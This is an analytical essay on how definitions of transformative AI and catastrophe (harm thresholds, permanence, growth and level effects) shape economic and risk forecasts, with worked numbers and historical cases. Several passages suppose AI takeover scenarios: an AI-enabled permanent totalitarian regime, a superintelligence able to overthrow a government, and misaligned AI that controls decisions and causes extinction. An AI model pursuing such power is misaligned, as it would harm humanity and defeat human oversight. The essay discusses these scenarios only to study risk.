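Harm-based definitions avoid this problem because they don't depend on what happens later. Suppose an amateur uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people, doctors contain it within a year, and population and output soon return to their earlier trends. The incident still meets OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also meets the company's requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", because deaths can't be reversed. A developer should try to prevent such an attack even if society would recover quickly.

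The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) uses a much stricter test, defining an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, separated "terminal" risks from "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or find ways to live with. A recession in one country is endurable, and so is the thinning of the ozone layer, although it affects the whole world.

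Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could have descendants. If 80 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would pass 8 billion again in about 460 years, a short time compared with the billion years Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable. The 99% war would be the worst event in history by any harm-based definition, but it might not be an existential catastrophe.

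Humanity could lose its future permanently without going extinct. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also includes a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover and a dystopia they can't escape. Bostrom's list includes *recurrent collapse*, in which civilisation falls and recovers endlessly. Each collapse is temporary, but humanity never gets beyond a certain point.

Permanence is hard to use as a test because nobody can observe it at the time. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks likely to last for ever. Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living under the regime could never be certain that one had happened, because the regime might still fall.

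Greaves also considers a definition based on expected value, which people can apply sooner. Suppose that on the day of the takeover there is an 80% chance the regime will be permanent. A permanent regime would destroy 95% of the future's value, and a short-lived one would destroy almost none. The expected loss is about 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe under this definition as soon as it happens. It remains one even if rebels overthrow the regime five years later. This sounds odd, but on the day of the takeover there was only a 20% chance that the regime would be temporary.

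"Practically irreversible" falls between these two definitions. It depends mainly on whether anyone has the means to undo a change, which people can investigate without waiting to see how long the change lasts. They could still get it wrong, since observers often underestimate what a determined opposition can do.

### Five paths for one economy

In economic definitions, "temporary" can describe either the growth rate or the level of output. A boom can leave the economy permanently larger even after growth returns to normal. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 134 after ten years. The table compares this baseline with five other paths.

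| Path | Fastest growth in any year | Output after ten years | Compared with steady growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady 3% growth | 3% | 134 | – |
| A 10% fall, made good by year four | 7% | 134 | The same |
| A one-off 10% gain | 13% | 148 | 10% higher |
| Two years at 30%, then 3% | 30% | 214 | 59% higher |
| 30% every year | 30% | 1,379 | About ten times as high |
| A 25% collapse, reversed the next year, then 3% | 33% | 127 | 6% lower |

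In the path with a 10% fall, output is 10% below its trend in the first year, 6.7% below in the second, 3.3% below in the third and back on trend in the fourth. These shortfalls add up to 20% of a year's output, though comparing only the start and end of the decade would miss them because output still reaches 134. In the United States, where output is about $30 trillion a year, such a slump caused by AI would cost roughly $6 trillion, far more than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

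The one-off gain is a level effect, so it is permanent but never grows in proportion to the economy. Two years of 30% growth also produce a level effect, but a much larger one, which puts output about 16 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Most people would notice that, but few would compare it with the industrial revolution. Only 30% growth every year is a growth effect that lasts the whole decade, and by the end output is more than six times as high as it would be with the two-year boom.

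A growth effect can be temporary and still be transformative, as long as the change in how people live lasts. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses estimates that put world output per person, in 1990 dollars, at no more than about $200 in 1800 and at $6,539 in 2000. At 30% annual growth with a constant population, that 33-fold increase would take a little over 13 years. If growth then stopped completely, people would still have had two centuries' worth of industrial progress.

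The last path in the table has the fastest growth in any single year and the lowest final output. Output falls from 100 to 75, then rises 33% to return to 100. If the test for transformation is just "30% growth in a year", this economy passes, even though it would have done better without the disruption. Measuring growth from the previous peak corrects this. The collapse and recovery then count as no growth over two years, while the two-year boom still averages 30% a year.

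### Will AI's effect on growth last?

Most useful inventions only produce a level effect. If a new tool cuts companies' costs by 10% and takes five years to spread, productivity grows about 2 percentage points a year faster during those five years, and then the extra growth stops. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of invention that can raise growth for longer. *General-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, spread widely, keep improving and lead to other inventions. *Inventions in the method of invention* make research cheaper. The paper presents suggestive evidence that generative AI is both.

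Part of their evidence is that computing keeps getting cheaper. In 2007, a $349 graphics processor could do 0.3 trillion operations per second, while in 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, so each dollar bought almost 60 times as much computing. Companies that have finished adopting one generation of AI may therefore soon have a reason to adopt the next. But cheaper computing doesn't guarantee faster growth in the rest of the economy, and Baily and colleagues also describe barriers such as regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs.

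A lasting growth effect and a temporary one look the same while adoption is still under way. In one survey that Baily and colleagues cite, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Productivity could grow faster for years just because the other 87% were catching up. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses a statistical model to estimate whether the US economy has entered a period of sustained fast growth. Neither of its two productivity measures gave a strong enough signal to conclude that it has, and the probability based on total factor productivity was fairly low.

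The difference between the two effects can be small at first. EIG calculates that the rise in American productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would, if it lasted, make output per person 7% higher after a decade. That is less than the one-off gain of 10% in the table. The gain from faster growth would pass 10% after about 14 years and keep rising.

### The 2020 rebound

The collapse and recovery in the table closely resemble those of US output in 2020. As the pandemic closed businesses, output fell at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter. It then grew at an annual rate of 33.4% in the third, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). Growth in that quarter was above Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

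An annual rate shows how much output would change if one quarter's change were repeated for four quarters. The actual quarterly changes were a fall of 9.0% and then a rise of 7.5%. Since 0.91 × 1.075 is 0.978, output after the record rise was still about 2% lower than before the fall.

The problem remains even when growth is measured over full calendar years. Macao's economy depends on tourists, who mostly stayed away until 2023. Output then grew by 80.5% in a single year, according to *Gross domestic product for the whole year and the 4th quarter* by DSEC, the territory's statistics service. This brought it back to only a little over 80% of its 2019 level. DSEC later gave the growth figure as 75.1%, which would still pass any growth test proposed for AI. Even after another year of growth, output in 2024 was only 86.4% of its 2019 level, according to the Macau Daily Times' *GDP reaches MOP403b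 in 2024 with 8.8% growth* (2025).

### Was the Black Death temporary?

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of the people in the regions it struck. Muehlhauser estimates that it killed about 9.7% of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, slightly more than Genghis Khan's conquests and over three times the share that died in the Second World War. Global life expectancy seems to have quickly returned to roughly its previous level. None of the deadliest events in recorded history seems to have had a lasting effect even on world population.

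Muehlhauser therefore doesn't count the Black Death as transformative, and asks how many people a catastrophe would have to kill before it could undo the gains of the industrial revolution. The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1% of the world's population and didn't come close to undoing them. Muehlhauser multiplies this by four, rounds to 15%, and would start to worry seriously about a permanent reversal at that point. Muehlhauser calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and adds that a global authoritarian regime could cause a permanent reversal with far fewer deaths. Fifteen percent was about 1.1 billion people when Muehlhauser made the estimate, or 22 million times the 50 deaths that recent harm-based thresholds use.

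Some economic historians think the Black Death had a lasting effect. The World Economic Forum's *What does the Black Death teach us about development?* (2014) summarises the argument. With so many workers dead, the survivors could demand higher wages. Joachim Voth links the plague to western Europeans marrying later and having fewer children, which kept labour scarce and wages high. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap energy later made it worthwhile to invent machines that replaced workers. If both are right, the plague lasted eight years but helped cause the industrial revolution four centuries later.

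*Microbes and Markets* tests part of this argument using English wages and prices from 1210 to 1800. The English economy became more efficient after the plague, even though it was smaller, but the improvement disappeared when the population grew again in the sixteenth century. This weakens the case for a permanent effect in England, though it doesn't rule out effects through marriage or wages elsewhere.

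Muehlhauser is also sceptical that past disasters had hidden effects on the course of history, because the industrial revolution seems to have needed many conditions at once. Ancient Greek inventors, for example, had a working steam engine, but no industrial revolution followed. Still, the English case shows that whether a disruption counts as temporary depends on the period considered. An efficiency gain that lasts more than 150 years is temporary to an economic historian, but it would have outlasted anyone born in 1400.

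### The outages of November 2026

A much smaller disruption began on 11 November 2026, when a fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other workplace tools around the world. Two days later, a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had technical problems over the following days.

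The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not responsible. The NSA's outage may have been indirectly linked to AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to restart after technicians patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and AI had helped find those flaws.

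Suppose investigators had instead found that an AI agent caused all five outages. If the outages had stopped 5% of American work for one day, they would have cost at most about $4 billion, since people could do some of the work later. That is more than the $1 billion threshold in several harm-based definitions, although a lawyer might question whether five outages were a single incident and whether lost work counts as damage. The loss would be about 0.01% of the year's output, too small to notice in the growth figures. The disruption would not be practically irreversible either, because engineers restored the systems within hours or days.

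The answer changes a little if the outages keep happening. If a similar failure cut a day's output by 5% every month, the yearly loss would be 0.6 of a day's output, or 0.16% of annual output. People would recover from each outage, but output would stay 0.16% below its potential for as long as the failures continued. The growth rate would dip once and then return to normal, even while the outages continued.

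### Workers who never recover

Total employment can recover from automation even if many of the people who lost their jobs don't. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 clerks with AI, and a year later other companies hire 1,000 recent graduates to do new kinds of work. Total employment is back where it started, but the clerks may still be looking for jobs, which you couldn't see from the total alone.

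Suppose a 50-year-old clerk who earns $60,000 a year is out of work for a year, then takes a job that pays $45,000 until retirement at 65. The clerk loses $60,000 in the first year and $15,000 in each of the next 14, a total of $270,000, or four and a half years of the old salary. Economists who follow people after mass layoffs have often found that long-serving employees tend to earn less for many years, even after they find other work. This is partly because a new employer has no use for much of what they knew about the old one.

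AI may not affect everyone in this way. Agrawal and colleagues summarise research by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre on how well American workers could adapt to losing a job. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are well placed to find other work. But 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and have little ability to adapt. If each of them permanently earned $9,000 a year less, together they would lose about $65 billion a year, or around 0.2% of American output. Even modest gains elsewhere would hide a loss of that size in the national total.

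The early industrial revolution shows how long a "temporary" disruption can last. Machines spread through British industry from about 1760, but the gains in well-being took many decades to build up. UnHerd (2019), which defends the period against its grim reputation, dates the substantial rise in real wages to around 1850. By then, a handloom weaver who was 20 in 1800, and whose trade the power loom destroyed, would have been 70. Historians still dispute how much industry was to blame for workers' poverty. According to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, some economic historians think people were poor because the world had gone so long without industry.

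Both the weaver and the historian could be right about whether the harm was temporary. The weaver's lost career was irreversible, since nobody could give back those 50 years, while British workers as a group became much better off. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge permanence by the effect on society or an important part of it, so only the change in the trade would count as transformative. A harm-based definition could include the weaver's losses, but the ones that companies use probably wouldn't, because the losses come gradually and are remediable. A government could compensate the workers, even if none ever does.

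Work as a whole might also never recover. In a model by Pascual Restrepo that Agrawal and colleagues describe, wages in the long run approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People could still have jobs, perhaps even reasonably well-paid ones, but workers would receive almost none of the growth. That would count as a permanent change under all of these definitions except those that require a disaster.

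### How a short shock can leave a permanent mark

An economy may recover only partly from a disruption. The four-year slump in the table costs 20% of a year's output. If output then stays 2% below its old trend because some companies closed and nobody replaced them, the economy loses the same amount again every ten years. Over a lifetime, most of the loss would come after the slump ended.

Some of the damage lasts because it affects people who were young at the time. Greaves notes that a pandemic such as COVID-19 has educational, economic and cultural after-effects, and that these arguably count towards the size of the catastrophe. A child who was seven when schools closed in 2020 will probably still be working in the 2070s, so any loss of earnings from the missed lessons could last half a century longer than the closures.

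People can also become dependent on something they adopted in an emergency. A hospital that loses half its administrators in a pandemic might let AI run its admissions for a few months. By the time replacements are available, it may have redesigned its procedures around the software and lost the people who knew how to work without it. The change would then be hard to reverse, even though nobody decided to make it permanent.

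Knowledge is even harder to take back. The war ended within weeks of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but governments have had to live with nuclear weapons ever since. A leak of a dangerous AI model could also have lasting effects. The company might fix the security hole in an afternoon, but copies of the model's weights could remain on thousands of computers it couldn't reach.

A short crisis can also change who holds power. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a country's communications on the weekend of an election, and the president postpones the vote and takes emergency powers. Engineers restore the network by Monday. No one has died, and the damage is too small to meet any harm-based threshold. But if the president never gives up the emergency powers, and uses AI surveillance to stop opponents from organising, the attack will have changed the country permanently.

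## How does the definition change what forecasters predict?

Some recent forecasts about AI seem to contradict each other but could all be right, because they concern different events. Some researchers think AI could outdo top human experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. Economists expect American output to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, much as it does now. A panel of AI specialists thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that dangerous AI capabilities will lead to a catastrophe by late 2030. Only answers to the same question can show how much forecasters disagree.

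### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is the best-known example of how much wording matters. The median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for much the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date therefore shouldn't be later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

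Forecasts have varied much less over time than with the definition used. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives medians of 2061 and about 2059 from two earlier surveys that asked about tasks. Between the first of these surveys and the 2023 one, AI went from a specialist subject to a product used by millions, and the median moved by 14 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it almost five times as far.

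The answer choices in a survey also affect what forecasters appear to predict. Chow and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists said AI would increase world growth over the next decade. The survey defined that answer as a range of 4% to 6%, and many who chose it commented that they expected a smaller increase. The 64% figure therefore overstates how many of them expected an increase that large.

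Lists of AI forecasts often mix different targets. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives five arrival dates for transformative AI, from 2027 to 2047. The 2030 date comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 2033 from a model by the research group Epoch AI, and 2040 from Cotra's model of computing power. The 2047 date is the survey's estimate for machines that can do every task. The 20-year spread therefore reflects disagreement about both how fast AI is improving and what is being predicted.

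### Forecasts of what AI can do

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. A company has an *Automated Coder* when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Suppose the engineers could build 100 features a month without AI, AI could build 120 without the engineers, and together they could build 500. The company has an Automated Coder, because 120 is more than 100. But losing the engineers would cut its output from 500 features a month to 120, so AI could pass this milestone without anyone losing a job.

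A *Superhuman AI Researcher* must pass a similar test against a team of the world's best human researchers. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* must be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

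Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

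These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group's supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such a slowdown, while some members assumed there would be none. In August the group decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. Suppose Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 under that assumption, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. The overall chance that it arrives before 2028 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

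Two founders of Google DeepMind also made predictions in 2026. Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower bar, so the earlier date doesn't mean that Legg expects AGI a year or two sooner than Hassabis. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Almost any human would fail that test, so an AI could fail it too and still do most of the world's paid work.

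In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year without a slowdown. This forecast defines the capability by the harm it would make possible, so it could come true even if the system never left the data centre and the government stayed in power.

### Forecasts of growth

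Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public.

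Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not companies were using it.

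On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. They still expected ordinary growth, with a median forecast of 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Assuming the rapid scenario, their median for the late 2040s was 3.5%, compared with 4% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI specialists. Growth at any of these rates would greatly affect the US government's budget, but none is close to the 20% to 30% in Cotra's definition.

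These figures are compatible with transformative AI arriving. The survey covered average growth in the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, so its results wouldn't reflect a boom between those periods. For example, if AI doubled American output in the 2030s and growth then settled at 3.5%, the economists' forecast for the late 2040s would be exactly right.

The medians also don't show how likely respondents think extreme growth is. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7% in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist gave the same chance to growth above 9.3%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they capped growth at 10% to stop a few very high answers from dominating the results. Some AI specialists' forecasts were well above that. The cap is sensible for measuring typical disagreement, but it removes the part of the distribution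 that matters to anyone who defines transformative AI as 30% growth.

### Most tasks or all tasks?

Economists disagree about *explosive growth* (growth far above anything in recent history) partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues summarise the main positions. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it affects are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, but expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

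At the other extreme, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research. Higher output funds more research, which raises output further, so growth keeps accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also describe regulatory and physical limits that could prevent it. Acemoglu could accept this estimate without changing his own, because his estimate is for AI that does a limited set of tasks.

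A simple model shows why the share of tasks AI takes over matters so much. Suppose everything the economy produces requires many tasks in fixed proportions, with workers spread evenly among them. If AI takes over a share *f* of the tasks at no cost, and all the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output compared with before | Annual growth if the rise takes 25 years |
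| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 3.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 9.6% |
| 99% | 100 times | 20.2% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

In every row of the table except the last, the extra growth stops once the workers have moved (a level effect). Actual growth would be slower than the table suggests, because companies take time to adopt AI and workers take time to retrain. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks. An economist who took that to mean 60% and an engineer who took it to mean 99% could give very different growth forecasts even if they agreed about how the economy works.

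Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly disagree about whether such AI will arrive and largely agree about what it would do to the economy. If economists were certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by about 1 point, from 2.5% to 3.5%. If they also adopted the AI specialists' view of that scenario, it would rise by another 1.8 points. But the scenarios leave room for interpretation, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about what the AI can do.

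### Forecasts of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) contains the largest recent set of harm forecasts. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years in a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible damage such as the global collapse of democracy.

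The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including the centralisation of power and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

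These probabilities would likely be much lower if only deaths counted. The two numerical thresholds equate to $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so financial losses can meet this definition of catastrophe relatively easily. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of annual American output. If AI cost six million American workers $9,000 a year each, they would lose more than $100 billion within two years, although nobody would have died and growth might look normal. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds for deaths, money and political damage may not be equally severe.

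Adding up the 24 probabilities does not give the chance of a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If all 24 risks described the same event, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. The categories do overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

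The study also reports averages, whereas many surveys report medians. If nine experts think a catastrophe has a 2% chance and one thinks it has a 92% chance, the average is 11% and the median is 2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one survey's average with another's median could think the two groups of experts disagree when they hold the same views.

Forecasts of extinction are usually lower. Saeri and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of machine-learning researchers from the same year, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if human-level AI arrived. Including disempowerment and assuming that human-level AI arrives should both make the probability higher.

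People often use *p(doom)* for all these numbers, but *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. One forecaster might reach an 8% chance of extinction from AI by assuming an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. Another might reach 8% by assuming a 16% chance of arrival and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone. The second forecaster considers the technology much more dangerous, but both would give the same answer to a question about extinction by 2100.

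People who repeat a forecast can change even the outcome it predicts. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six as a probability of human extinction. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which also includes collapses and dystopias that people survive, so his probability of extinction alone must be lower.

The table puts the recent forecasts beside the older ones that people still cite.

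| Kind | What the forecast concerns | Who and when | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Capability | "AIs that can automate all white-collar work", before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% |
| Capability | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65%, provisionally |
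| Capability | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Demis Hassabis, 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Capability for harm | Superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year, without a slowdown | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | One in three |
| Growth | Average US GDP growth in the five years to 2030 | Karger and colleagues, four groups, October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.4–2.5% |
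| Growth | Average US GDP growth in the five years to 2050, if AI progress is rapid | The same four groups | 3.5% (economists) to 5.3% (AI specialists) |
| Growth | Explosive growth by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labour | Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024 | About 50% |
| Harm | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities, within five years | Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts, late 2025 | 21.5% |
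| Harm | Human extinction from AI this century | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | About 3% |

### Outcomes that rule each other out

Forecasts of growth and harm also affect each other, because some catastrophes would make faster growth impossible. Suppose a growth takeoff would happen at a constant rate of 4% a year. If nothing could prevent it, the chance of a takeoff within 25 years would be

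1 − e^(−0.04 × 25) = 63%.

Now add a catastrophe that happens at a rate of 1% a year and permanently rules out a takeoff. Four-fifths of the total rate of 5% belongs to the takeoff, so it comes first in four-fifths of the cases where either event happens. Its chance within 25 years is

(0.04 ÷ 0.05) × (1 − e^(−0.05 × 25)) = 57%.

There is also a 14% chance that the catastrophe comes first, and a 29% chance that neither happens. Two forecasters could agree on both rates and still give different answers if one assumes no catastrophe and the other accounts for the possibility of one.

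"If nothing goes terribly wrong" can mean two things. The 63% figure assumes that the catastrophe can't happen. If it can happen but hasn't prevented a takeoff by year 25, the chance that a takeoff has happened is 57 ÷ (57 + 29), or about 67%. This is higher because an early takeoff leaves less time for a catastrophe to prevent it.

The same effect changes median dates. If only the takeoff is possible, its chance reaches 50% after about 17 years. Adding the possibility of the catastrophe delays that to almost 20 years. If the catastrophe were as likely as the takeoff, the chance of a takeoff would approach 50% but never reach it. A forecaster asked for a median date would then have to answer "never", even if a takeoff were quite likely in the next 20 years.

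A growth takeoff may not rule out a later catastrophe, even if a catastrophe would rule out a takeoff. In that case, the total chance of catastrophe over 25 years is 22%, including about 8% in which growth takes off first. Most of the harms in companies' and governments' definitions wouldn't rule out a takeoff. Even a pandemic that killed millions might only delay one. Extinction would prevent a takeoff, and a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might too, though most people wouldn't call the ban a catastrophe.

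### One interest rate for two outcomes

Chow and colleagues call AI transformative if it causes either world economic growth of more than 30% a year, which they label aligned, or human extinction, which they label unaligned. They argue that expecting either outcome should raise *real interest rates*, the return that lenders receive after inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

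In a standard model, the relationship is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + (*γ* × expected growth in consumption) + yearly chance of extinction,

where *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is about 3%. Now suppose investors learn that there is a 20% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next decade. The yield on a ten-year bond rises to 5.1%. If they instead learn that there is a 20% chance of extinction within the decade, it rises to 5.3%. The two outcomes could hardly be more different, but bond yields would look almost the same.

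Using inflation-linked bonds and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real interest rates. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates.

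This joint definition suits an investor deciding how much to save, because both outcomes make saving less attractive. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether to prepare for sudden wealth or prevent extinction. It also excludes many other effects AI could have, such as raising growth to 10%, killing a million people or keeping a dictator in power forever.

Bond market evidence has become harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates when leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users moved their forecasts for general AI to an earlier date. If good news about AI makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction,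 yields should have risen.

In the simplest model, with *γ* equal to 2, the average release made investors lower either their forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi count a world without scarcity as extreme too, because money would be worth little to people who could have whatever they wanted. A bond yield can't distinguish that world from extinction. Comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date can help rule out a change in the chance of either extreme, but it can't show which extreme investors had in mind.

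Another explanation is that the people who buy bonds aren't the ones who expect to get rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, workers may expect to become poorer and want to save more, even as the economy booms. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite effect. In its model, people expect wealth to bring a strategic advantage once AI arrives, which could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

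Growth of 11% would be transformative by some definitions but is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues had in mind. Their argument might still hold for explosive growth if enough of the benefits reached bondholders. It is a weaker test for transformative AI in general, because a country could become much richer while interest rates stayed low.

A rise in interest rates would not be conclusive evidence of transformative AI either, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if their investments never transform the economy. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to AI companies' spending plans, though oil prices were also raising inflation.

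### Growth followed by extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put growth and extinction in the same model. They begin with AI that can do all economically valuable work and has taken over the important decisions. People become enormously rich if the AI's goals match human interests, but humanity may die out if they don't. Extinction could come at once or much later, perhaps because the AI gains a new ability or because a risk that had been building up leads to disaster.

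If extinction comes after a period of rapid growth, the growth forecast and the extinction forecast can both come true. If output grew by 25% a year for 12 years and everyone then died, the economy would have become more than 14 times as large, and someone who predicted transformative AI, defined by growth, would have been right every year. Until the last year, the growth figures could have been identical to those in a future where everyone survived.

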